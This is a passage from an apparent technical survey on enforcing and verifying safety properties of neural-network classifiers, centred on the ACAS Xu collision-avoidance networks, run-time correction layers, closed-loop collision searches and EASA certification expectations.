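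A small change to the weights can still greatly change the network's answers. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues point out that neither method uses the original training data, so nothing in the calculation protects accuracy on ordinary inputs. Leino and colleagues also warn that this kind of repair can reduce accuracy on inputs outside the property's precondition. The property doesn't restrict the network's answers on those inputs, so any such loss comes entirely from the repair method.

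## Correcting the output at run time without changing a correct answer

Retraining a network to remove violations can change its answers on inputs that had none. Leino and colleagues leave the network unchanged and add a small program after it, which they call a self-correcting layer. The layer checks every output against the safety properties. If an output breaks one, the layer rearranges the scores before passing them on. It uses only the input and the scores, so it works the same way for a network of any size.

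### How the layer rearranges the scores

For each input, the layer takes these steps:

1. Check the output against the properties. If it satisfies them all, return it unchanged.
2. Otherwise, collect the postconditions of every property whose precondition the input meets.
3. Expand these postconditions into a list of alternatives. Each alternative is a set of comparisons, such as "class 0 above class 2", and an output that satisfies any one alternative satisfies all the postconditions.
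4. Move to the front of the list the alternatives that let the current top class stay on top, which are those that place no other class above it.
5. Take the first alternative on the list whose comparisons don't form a loop. If they all do, return no answer.
6. Sort the classes into an order that fits the chosen comparisons.
7. Reassign the existing scores in that order, with the highest score going to the first class.

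If the comparisons don't form a loop, at least one order satisfies them all, so the corrected output satisfies every property. The layer fails to return an answer only where the properties contradict each other. The nine ACAS Xu ordering properties never overlap, so they can't contradict each other.

The output [100, 900, 300, 140, 500] is accurate but unsafe. Property 2 gives four alternatives for correcting it, placing class 0 above class 1, 2, 3 or 4. Placing class 0 above class 1 (weak left) would mean weak left no longer had the top score, so the layer moves that alternative to the end of the list and takes the next one, class 0 above class 2.

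Many class orders satisfy that comparison. Leino and colleagues use 1, 4, 0, 2, 3 in their example. Assigning the scores in that order, from highest to lowest, gives 900 to class 1, 500 to class 4, 300 to class 0, 140 to class 2 and 100 to class 3. The corrected output is [300, 900, 140, 100, 500]. Weak left still has the highest score, and clear of conflict now has the third highest.

They present this order as one possible result of the sort, but the method in their appendix gives another. That method assigns each class a sort value, the lowest score among the class itself and all the classes that must rank above it. It then sorts by these values and breaks ties in favour of the class that must rank higher. Class 2 must rank below class 0, so its sort value drops from 300 to 100, and the order becomes 1, 4, 3, 0, 2.

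The table compares these results with those of the other two alternatives that keep weak left on top. "Pairs reversed" is the number of pairs of classes whose order changes, and "total change" is the sum of the absolute changes in the five scores.

| Comparison | Corrected scores | Pairs reversed | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 above class 2 (published example) | [300, 900, 140, 100, 500] | 2 | 400 |
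| Class 0 above class 2 (appendix method) | [140, 900, 100, 300, 500] | 2 | 400 |
| Class 0 above class 3 (appendix method) | [140, 900, 300, 100, 500] | 1 | 80 |
| Class 0 above class 4 (appendix method) | [140, 900, 500, 300, 100] | 3 | 800 |

Placing class 0 above class 3 is the mildest correction, because it only swaps the two lowest classes. But after checking that the top class can stay, the layer takes the first alternative on the list, even if a later one is milder.

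That choice can change what the aircraft does. Suppose ACAS Xu assigns equal probability to two states of an encounter. In state A the network gives the scores above, and in state B it gives scores that satisfy property 2. Suppose also that all these scores match the table's, except that the network gives clear of conflict 100 in state A and the table gives it 150.

| | Clear | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right | Highest |
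|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 100 | 900 | 300 | 140 | 500 | weak left |
| State B | 300 | 0 | 700 | 200 | 100 | weak right |
| **Average, no correction** | 200 | 450 | 500 | 170 | 300 | weak right |
| **Average, published correction of A** | 300 | 450 | 420 | 150 | 300 | weak left |
| **Average, mildest correction of A** | 220 | 450 | 500 | 150 | 300 | weak right |

With the table's scores, weak right has the highest average. The uncorrected network also leads to weak right, even though it violates the property. The published correction lowers the score for weak right by 160 points in state A, and the aircraft turns left instead. The correction that changes the scores least avoids this, and a developer could modify the layer to try every alternative and keep that one. This would take little computation for property 2. Leino and colleagues considered using a general-purpose solver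 to keep as much of the original order as possible, but found that calling one made poor use of the graphics processor.

Even the mildest correction can't recover a score that the network got badly wrong, as with "clear" in the earlier example with three advisories.

### Why a correct top class stays on top

A correction layer is transparent if it keeps the network's top class whenever some permitted output has that class on top. Leino and colleagues prove that their layer is transparent. If such an output exists, it satisfies at least one alternative on the list. That alternative can't contain a loop or place another class above the network's top class. Step 4 moves all alternatives of this kind to the front, so the layer chooses one of them. In the sort, the top class keeps its own score, which is the highest, and every other class gets a value no higher than its own score, so the top class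 comes first again.

Their accuracy-preservation theorem follows from transparency. It assumes that at every input, some permitted output has the oracle's class on top. Under that assumption, the corrected network is accurate wherever the original was. The proof is short:

- Take any input where the original network is accurate, so that its top class is the oracle's class.
- By the assumption, some permitted output has the oracle's class on top.
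- That class is also the network's top class, so transparency requires the correction to keep it.
- The corrected network is therefore accurate at this input too.

The argument applies to each input separately, so it holds regardless of how often each kind of input occurs. But it covers only the top class of each output. ACAS Xu combines several outputs, and its decision can change even when every top class stays the same, as the two-state example shows.

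### When the correction changes the answer

The theorem's assumption always holds for property 2, which allows any class to be the top class, but it can fail for property 3, which forbids clear of conflict as the top class. Suppose someone applied property 3 to one of the three networks that Katz and colleagues exempted from it, at an input where clear of conflict is the correct answer. If the network's output is [900, 500, 300, 140, 100], its top class is correct but forbidden. The layer changes the output to [500, 900, 300, 140, 100], which satisfies the property but gives the wrong answer, because weak left is now the top class.

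Leino and colleagues designed the layer to enforce the properties even when they conflict with the correct answer. A mistaken property will therefore override correct answers wherever it applies, and the corrected scores look just like ordinary ones. This makes it more important to test the properties against labelled examples before using the layer.

The same correction can also make a wrong answer right, which happens if the oracle's class for that output is weak left. If the oracle's class is weak right, the network is wrong before and after the correction. As long as the oracle satisfies the properties, the layer can raise accuracy but can't lower it.

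For property 3, the new top class is always the network's second choice, which is reasonable. Property 8, which allows only clear of conflict or weak left on top, can produce a worse replacement. Suppose the network's output is [100, 500, 300, 900, 140], which makes strong left the top class and weak left the second choice. Neither alternative can keep strong left on top, so the layer takes whichever one the property lists first. If that is clear of conflict, it moves from last place to first, ahead of weak left. Transparency doesn't prevent this, because it protects only the original top class.

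In this case, the published sorting method also gives the other four classes the same sort value, 100, so their original order has no effect on the result. Both problems have simple fixes. The layer could choose the alternative whose top class had the higher original score and use the original scores to break any remaining ties. These ties occur only between classes with no required order, so breaking them this way can't cause a violation.

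### Results and running time

With the layer added, all 45 ACAS Xu networks satisfy the ordering properties that apply to them, and the vehicle-collision network satisfies all 500 of its properties. This follows from Leino and colleagues' proof, so they didn't need a verifier. They measured no loss of accuracy on either task, whereas ART lowered accuracy on both. But no test point needed a new top class, so accuracy was unlikely to change in these tests.

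On CIFAR-100, the requirement was that the predicted class's group fill the top five places. The layer removed every violation, again without reducing accuracy. This follows from the theorem, because any class can be on top as long as the rest of its group comes next. But the original network almost always broke the requirement, so the layer changes nearly every output. If the network recognises a whale but ranks "beaver" 60th, the layer gives "beaver" one of the five highest scores. A program that averages these scores would then treat "beaver" as a strong candidate because it is in the same group as "whale", whatever the picture looks like.

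| Network | Added time per input | Increase in prediction time |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0.26 ms | under 8× |
| Vehicle collision | about 0.5 ms | under 3× |
| CIFAR-100, small network | 0.77 ms | about 12× |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.82 ms | about 6× |

The time the layer adds hardly depends on the network's size. It takes only slightly longer on ResNet-50 than on the far smaller CIFAR-100 network. These times come from a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, so they don't show how fast the layer would run on an older aircraft computer.

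In the worst case, the running time grows in proportion to

log(*m*) · *p*₁ · *p*₂ · … + *m* · log(*m*),

where *m* is the number of classes and each *p* is the number of alternatives in one property. The product counts the combinations of alternatives from different properties. In tests with randomly generated properties, however, Leino and colleagues found that adding properties or alternatives made little difference, while adding classes slowed the layer down. It usually finds an acceptable alternative early and skips the rest.

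An average running time can hide the slow cases. The layer is slowest when it rejects every alternative and returns no answer, or when the only acceptable alternative comes last in a long list. A real-time system has a deadline for each input, so its developers need a limit on the list's length, though the lists stay short for ACAS Xu.

The layer also avoids the rounding problem that Szász and colleagues identified in verifiers. It checks the scores the deployed network produces and only compares and reorders them, so it adds no rounding of its own. Exact ties still need a rule, since swapping two equal scores can't put one class above the other.

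### Layers that enforce class hierarchies

Other researchers build similar layers for multi-label classifiers, which can assign several classes to one input. The classifier gives each class a score between 0 and 1 and predicts every class whose score exceeds a threshold. *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2021) gives the example of labelling X-ray images. If the classifier predicts "stomach", it must also predict "gastrointestinal system", because the stomach is part of that system.

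The network C-HMCNN enforces such rules by raising each class's score to the highest score among the class and all its subclasses. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the network initially scores "stomach" 0.7 and "gastrointestinal system" 0.4. C-HMCNN raises the 0.4 to 0.7 and predicts both classes. A general class can never score below its subclasses, so the rules hold for any threshold.

This correction doesn't change a fully correct set of labels, provided that the correct labels obey the hierarchy, but it can change a correct label when another label is wrong. If the image shows a knee, the network was wrong about "stomach" but right to leave out "gastrointestinal system", and the layer makes a second mistake by adding it. Lowering "stomach" to 0.4 would have satisfied the rule and removed the original mistake. It would have been the wrong choice for an image of a stomach, though, so the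 rule alone can't determine which score to change.

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz therefore train the network and the layer together, which requires a special loss function. Suppose an image belongs to the general class but not the subclass, and the network scores the general class 0.1 and the subclass 0.3. The layer outputs 0.3 for both. With the ordinary loss, training would raise the subclass score, because that also raises the output for the general class. Their loss ignores subclasses that don't apply to the image when it evaluates the general class, so the network learns to raise the general score and lower the subclass score.

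A later version, CCN, also handles rules with "not", such as "if the image shows the abdomen but neither its middle nor its upper part, it shows the lower part". It adds the smallest set of classes that satisfies the rules and never removes a class the network predicted. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz report that CCN outperformed the best existing methods in tests on 38 datasets. Leino and colleagues tried training a network through their own layer, but this gave no clear advantage over adding the layer after training.

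### Layers that enforce limits on the scores

A layer that only rearranges scores can't enforce property 1, which requires "clear of conflict" to score at least −1,500, because all five scores may be below that limit. Layers for linear constraints can change the scores themselves, so they can enforce both limits on a score and comparisons between scores.

Constante Flores, Chen and Li (2025), in *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules*, blend the outputs of an ordinary network trained for accuracy and a simple "safe network" whose output satisfies the constraints for every allowed input. The blend uses just enough of the safe output to satisfy the constraints. For example, if strong right must outscore weak left, and the ordinary network scores strong right 40 points lower while the safe network scores it 10 points higher, the two scores are level when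 80% of the blend comes from the safe network. A strict rule would need slightly more. The method needs no search at run time, but in a case like this most of the output comes from a network not trained for accuracy.

Blending can fail for property 2, because a mixture of two permitted outputs may be forbidden. Clear of conflict isn't last in [1, 0, 4, 4, 4] or in [1, 4, 0, 4, 4], but it is last in their average, [1, 2, 2, 4, 4]. This can happen because the property joins its comparisons with "or". *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limit, since its layer handles any number of linear constraints but only if all of them must hold at once. The layer moves the output to the boundary of each possible combination of constraints, discards the results that break any constraint, and keeps the one closest to the original output. Property 5 has four comparisons joined by "and",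 which gives 15 combinations to try.

Two more recent layers do allow "or". Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the convexity assumption*, adjust the outputs one at a time in a fixed order, moving each to a permitted value near its original one. Pal and Li (2026), in *DisjunctiveNet*, adjust them all together and look for the permitted output that requires the smallest total change. For [100, 900, 300, 140, 500] and property 2, DisjunctiveNet would need to change the scores by a total of only slightly more than 40, for instance by raising the score for clear of conflict just above the score for strong left. The smallest rearrangement changes them by a total of 80.

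But the closest permitted output doesn't always keep the same top class. Suppose a rule for three classes requires class 1 to outscore class 0, or class 2 to outscore class 1, and the network outputs [10, 9, 0]. The smallest change puts class 1 narrowly above class 0, which makes class 1 the top class. The self-correcting layer would return [10, 0, 9], a much larger change that keeps class 0 on top. Transparency would help a system that uses only the predicted class, while the smaller change might suit one that adds up scores.

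Pal and Li report that their layer took 25 to 29 ms per input on a simulated cooling system, compared with less than a microsecond for the network alone. The version that guarantees every rule is satisfied combines the alternatives of all active rules, so it can become much slower as rules are added, like the self-correcting layer. They also tested the layer on blood cell classification, using rules that link active genes to cell types. The layer improved the classifier's accuracy score when there was little training data, but with more data the unconstrained network scored best, although it broke more of the rules.

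Some of those gene rules contradicted each other for particular cells. Pal and Li pass the network's output for these cells through unchanged, and exclude the cells when calculating the share of outputs that satisfy the rules. The self-correcting layer instead returns no answer when rules conflict. Users need to know which of these a layer does, because an unchanged output looks like a valid one.

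Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, compared several of these approaches on artificial tasks. For tasks with yes/no outputs, they counted an answer as accurate only if every output was correct. On the tasks where the ordinary network did worst, it broke the constraints on 10.5% of inputs. Replacing each output that broke a constraint with the nearest permitted one raised accuracy by 3.9%, while CCN+, a successor to CCN, raised it by 1.0%. With 16,000 training examples, replacing outputs still raised accuracy by 1.7%, but CCN+ lowered it by 1.3%.

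The gains from repair make sense because every correct answer in these tasks satisfies the constraints. An output that breaks them must be wrong, so changing it can't make a correct answer wrong. CCN+ lacks this guarantee because training with the layer also changes the network's other answers. On tasks with numerical outputs, the layer by Stoian and Giunchiglia increased the average error, while nearest-output repair slightly reduced it.

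The most accurate method on the yes/no tasks was a network that predicts the outputs one at a time, taking the earlier ones into account. Buleshnyi and colleagues didn't give it the constraints, but it learned them from the examples well enough to break them on only about 1% of inputs in the hardest setting. It doesn't guarantee that the constraints hold, so they suggest adding run-time repair.

### Correcting an output or rejecting it

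A system can also reject a suspect output instead of correcting it. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier in a critical system should withhold an answer that is likely to be wrong, so that the rest of the system can respond. For example, if a car's classifier is unsure about a road sign, the car could check its GPS data or ask the driver to take over. The nine designs they tested mostly turned wrong answers into rejections, not into correct answers. Too many rejections make a classifier useless, so the ideal design would reject every wrong answer and no correct ones.

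By that standard, rejection is a poor response to an output that is accurate but unsafe. Rejecting [100, 900, 300, 140, 500] would discard the correct advisory, weak left, because of an error at the bottom of the ranking, while correcting the output would remove the violation and keep the advisory.

The case for rejection is stronger when the violation concerns the top class, as with property 3, because the network's answer is then wrong if the oracle obeys the property. The correction replaces that answer with the network's second choice, which may be a turn in the wrong direction. A person or a backup system might choose better, but under property 3 the aircraft are less than a second apart horizontally, so there may not be time to consult one. Leino and colleagues similarly note that an unmanned aircraft using ACAS Xu can't just stop and report an error in mid-flight.

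A developer can choose between correction and rejection for each property. Violations that affect only the lower ranks are good candidates for correction. For violations that affect the top class, rejection is better if the system can reach a safe fallback in time. Otherwise, correction is better. In either case, the layer should pass on a flag with the scores. The consumer can then treat a replaced top class with more caution, and the developer can count how often the network needs correcting in service.

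Neither response to a violation helps with a wrong answer that satisfies every property, such as a turn in the wrong direction under property 3. Confidence checks like those Khokhar and colleagues discuss may catch some of these errors, but the researchers acknowledge that classifiers can be highly confident and wrong. Property checks don't rely on confidence, so a system can use both.

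## Reporting both measures and judging what a guarantee covers

A developer who has checked, retrained or corrected a network still has to tell others how good it is. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 labelled inputs, and 200 of them meet the precondition of property 2. The table shows invented results for those 200.

| | Satisfies the property | Breaks the property | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct top class | 170 | 20 | 190 |
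| Wrong top class | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| **Total** | 177 | 23 | 200 |

The network is 95% accurate on these inputs and breaks the property on 11.5% of them. In the accuracy figure, 20 of the 23 violations count as successes, and the other three count as errors only because the top class is wrong.

The violation rate should use only inputs that meet the precondition, because the other 9,800 inputs can't violate the property. A developer could make violations look rarer by dividing by the whole test set. The network would then violate the property on 0.23% of inputs, or be "99.77% safe", and adding more inputs that don't meet the precondition would improve the figure further.

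Even the right two percentages don't replace the table, because they don't determine how many outputs are accurate but unsafe. With 10 wrong answers and 23 violations, that number could be from 13 (if every wrong answer broke the property) to 23 (if none did). The table also shows that 85% of outputs are both accurate and safe.

The count of accurate but unsafe outputs is also a check on the property. For a property that restricts only the top class, such as property 3, this count should be zero. A nonzero count means that at least one label contradicts the property.

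With only 200 relevant inputs, the estimates are rough. If the inputs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the violation rate runs from about 8% to 17%. The bottom row, where the top class is wrong, has only ten inputs, so its 30% violation rate could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. These results therefore don't establish that violations are more common among wrong answers.

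If the system includes a self-correcting layer, the developer should report the table before and after correction. The corrected table will show no violations, but the uncorrected one matters to anyone who uses the scores because it shows that the layer rearranged 11.5% of the relevant outputs.

### Whose answers count as correct

The accuracy in such a table depends on where the labels came from. When Leino and colleagues compared their layer with ART on the ACAS Xu networks, they used labels produced by the original networks, so those networks score 100% by construction.

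Measuring a retrained network's accuracy against the original network's answers can hide whether retraining helped or hurt. Suppose the original matches the ACAS Xu table on 90 of 100 points, and the retrained network disagrees with the original on six points. Its measured accuracy is 94% whether it corrected six mistakes and now matches the table on 96 points, or got six previously correct points wrong and now matches on 84. With these labels, no method can score above the original, and every correction counts as an error.

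The comparison shows that the layer changed the networks' behavior less than ART did. That is a good reason for a developer who already trusts the original networks to prefer the layer, but it isn't evidence that the networks give good advice after either treatment.

No test point violated a property that restricts the top class, such as property 8, so the comparison also provides little evidence of how enforcing such properties affects accuracy. The layer's 100% result therefore depends partly on which points were in the sample.

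The sample also contains few points where property 2 applies. If the points covered the networks' full input ranges, property 2 would apply to about one point per network, or about 36 of the 180,000 points for the 36 networks that have to satisfy it.

Someone with access to the ACAS Xu table could run a better test by drawing a few thousand points from inside each precondition, labeling them from the table, and measuring how often the original and modified networks each match those labels. They should also report how often the two networks match each other, which is what the published comparison measured.

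### The right order with the wrong decision

A network can score perfectly on both accuracy and ordering properties and still lead the system that uses its outputs to the wrong decision. In the earlier example with two possible states, the network ranked "clear" last in both, and the aircraft turned left even though "clear" was the best choice overall. A self-correcting layer could keep "clear" out of last place by swapping the two lowest scores in each output.

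| | Clear | Left | Right | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected scores in state A (weight 0.6) | 0 | 10 | −1 | left |
| Corrected scores in state B (weight 0.4) | 0 | −1 | 10 | right |
| **Weighted total of corrected scores** | 0 | 5.6 | 3.4 | left |
| **Weighted total of true scores** | 8 | 6 | 4 | clear |

The aircraft still turns left. The corrected outputs rank all three advisories in the true order in both states, so they would satisfy even the strictest ordering rule. The remaining error is in the size of the scores. "Clear" should score 8, just behind the best advisory, but scores 0.

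A limit on the score errors would protect this decision. The weights add up to 1, so if every score is within *e* of its true value, every weighted total is too. The true total for "clear" is 2 points above the total for "left", so the decision can't change if *e* is less than 1. When the true totals are closer together, the limit has to be tighter, but a wrong choice then loses fewer points under the table's scoring.

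The result also depends on how the system using the scores combines them. Suppose A and B are two intruders instead of two possible states. ACAS X rates each advisory by its worst score across the intruders. With the corrected outputs, the worst scores for clear, left and right are 0, −1 and −1, so ACAS X correctly selects "clear". Julian and colleagues mention the alternative of adding the scores, which here gives 0, 9 and 9, so the aircraft turns.

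The worst-case rule succeeds here partly by luck, because it also compares scores from different outputs. If the network scored every advisory 5 points lower for intruder B, the ranking for B would stay the same, but the worst scores would become −5, −6 and −1, so the aircraft would turn right.

The ordering requirement is sufficient for the CIFAR-100 consumer, which only has to choose a class from the same group as some sample's top class. Suppose the top classes for three samples are whale, whale and shark. If every output satisfies the requirement, the consumer can choose only from the five classes in the whale's group and the five in the shark's group. Multiplying one sample's scores by 1,000 might change which class it chooses, but all ten are acceptable.

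That need is modest, since the consumer may still choose "beaver" when the picture shows a whale. But unlike the ordering properties of ACAS Xu, the example comes with an argument that if each output has the property, the consumer gets what it needs.

### Following the advice for a whole flight

A safety argument for ACAS Xu also has to cover behavior over time, because each advisory changes the aircraft's course and therefore the network's next input. A property of a single output is called open-loop because it ignores this feedback, while a closed-loop analysis follows the aircraft and the networks together. The vancomycin project had a proof covering the whole course of treatment, but the ten ACAS Xu properties include no equivalent proof for a whole flight.

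Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the 45 networks prevent collisions. They made the task as easy as possible for the networks by assuming perfect sensors, an ownship that follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and a single intruder that flies straight at constant speed. The system fails if there is a near mid-air collision, meaning that the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation left.

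Their method works backwards from these failures:

1. Divide all the possible near-collisions into small cells by position, speed and heading. The first attempt used steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 cells, counting the different previous advisories and whether the aircraft were changing relative altitude.
2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
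3. Round those earlier states to a grid and run the networks on them. Keep only the states where the network's advisory would have led into the cell.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no flight can reach that cell. If the aircraft are now more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, the method has found a complete encounter that ends in a near-collision.
5. Replay that encounter without rounding. If the aircraft still come too close, the original networks are unsafe. Otherwise, try again with a finer grid.

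The rounding leaves a finite number of inputs to check, so the method only has to run the networks on each one, without analysing their layers. It would work the same way for a much larger network.

The proof attempt failed because Bak and Tran found near-collisions that also happened with the original networks, usually in less than a minute. In the most worrying one, an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second while the ownship flies at 114. The ownship is already moving out of the intruder's path, and by Bak and Tran's starting figures, the aircraft would pass about 4,300 feet apart if neither turned. The network first advises "clear of conflict", then a weak right turn when the intruder is about 54,500 feet away. It keeps the ownship turning right, by almost 90 degrees in total, until the aircraft are 254 feet apart.

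None of the ten properties applies at any point in this encounter. Properties 1 to 4 require an ownship speed of at least 980 feet per second. Properties 5 and 6 require the two aircraft to fly in almost opposite directions, and the other four apply only to networks used at a different vertical separation. The ownship could therefore collide with this intruder even if its network satisfied all ten properties everywhere.

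It's also hard to say which output was wrong. A single weak turn with the intruder ten miles away isn't dangerous, but dozens of similar advisories in a row are. A rule for one output would therefore have to account for where the later ones will lead.

In another encounter, which lasts 159 seconds, the intruder is slower, flying at 390 feet per second. Shortly before the near-collision, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right. At that moment, the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, and the angle to it jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The aircraft have barely moved relative to each other, but the network's input has gone from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause. A robustness check that compares numerically close inputs would miss it, because the two angles are numerically far apart.

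The lower ranks played no part in any of these failures, because with one intruder, exact positions and no online costs, only the top class affects the simulated flight. Correcting every violation of property 2 would have left these encounters unchanged. More accurate networks might not have helped either. Bak and Tran didn't run the ACAS Xu table through the same encounters, and if the table gives the same advice, a perfectly accurate network would fail too.

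#### How simulation compares with the search

Random simulation found far fewer of these failures. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and each batch averaged about 17 near-collisions. In another 100 batches, the aircraft started at different altitudes and converged. These averaged 0.07 near-collisions per batch, so most had none.

The simulations also missed near-collisions at high ownship speeds. Across 150 million encounters with converging altitudes, no near-collision involved an ownship faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964. These simulations drew speeds and angles evenly from the whole operating range, so their results don't estimate how often near-collisions would happen in real airspace.

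Bak and Tran also warn about the usual way of judging collision avoidance systems, which compares the number of simulated near-collisions with and without the system. A system can do very well on this measure while causing some collisions, as in the encounter with the intruder from behind.

#### What Bak and Tran could prove

Most of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. This time the proof succeeded, after 32 minutes and 3.7 million cells. It failed again when they allowed speeds from 950 to 1,000.

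The successful proof covers the system that rounds its inputs, not the original networks. A manufacturer could make it apply to the real aircraft by installing the rounding step along with the networks, but the advice would be slightly less precise. The proof also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Between two checks, aircraft flying towards each other at these speeds can close by more than 2,000 feet, enough to cross the whole near-collision zone. Bak and Tran say they could extend the method to continuous time.

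The favourable assumptions make the failures more convincing, because the networks failed even without noise, delay or a manoeuvring intruder. But they also limit the proof, which doesn't cover an intruder that turns.

### Questions to ask about a guarantee

"Verified safe" can describe anything from a test on a few thousand points to a proof about a whole flight. A reviewer can find out which by asking these questions:

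- **What must the output satisfy, and when?** Ask for the exact precondition and postcondition, and for the share of expected inputs that meet the precondition. A proof about a region that aircraft rarely enter may be correct but of little use.
- **Is it a proof or a test result?** A test should come with its sample size and how the developer chose the inputs. A proof should come with the number of undecided cases.
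- **Which version of the system does it cover?** The developer may have proved the property for the network alone, while the aircraft uses scores that later software has corrected or penalised. Rounding in the deployed software can also make a difference.
- **Who supplied the correct answers?** Ask whether the labels came from an earlier network.
- **How does the property protect the final decision?** Ask for the argument that connects the two.
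- **Does it cover one output or a sequence?** For a sequence, ask what the analysis assumes about sensors, delays and the behaviour of others.
- **What would make it invalid?** Retraining the network can invalidate a proof, and so can a change to the consumer. A system that starts handling several intruders may depend on scores that nobody checked before.

### What aviation guidance expects beyond accuracy

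Aviation authorities are still working out what evidence to require for machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which develop aviation standards, describe the difficulty in slides about their joint work. In conventional engineering, developers can trace source code back to the functional requirements it implements, but they can't do this for a design produced by training. A written safety property gives the reviewer a requirement to check the finished network against, though it doesn't make the design traceable.

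The European Union Aviation Safety Agency summarised its approach in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific. EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably throughout its declared operational domain, meaning the conditions in which it is supposed to work. The expected evidence goes well beyond accuracy on a test set:

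- the validation should cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions
- the model should be robust and should generalise to inputs outside its training data
- the developer should connect this evidence to the safety assessment of the aircraft or service
- the operator should monitor the system in use for declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour

The paper doesn't discuss the ranking of classes, but its emphasis on intended function is relevant to it. If the aircraft's software adds up the scores for all five advisories, the network's function includes supplying good scores for all five, and evidence about the top class alone leaves part of that function untested. Similarly, a declared operational domain that includes very slow aircraft needs evidence for them, and Bak and Tran's results suggest that such evidence would be hard to produce for the ACAS Xu networks.

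EASA also wants the amount of evidence to match the risk and how much people rely on the system. A network that suggests options to a pilot may need less evidence than one that steers an unmanned aircraft by itself.

Much of this is still provisional. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. In June 2026, it opened a ten-week consultation on the third version of its technical concept paper, which adds techniques such as reinforcement learning. The second version, from 2024, lists robustness and the absence of "unintended behaviour" among the challenges it addresses. EASA states that this version isn't definitive or detailed guidance, but the agency can refer to it in individual certification projects. An applicant may therefore have to meet some of these expectations before formal rules exist.
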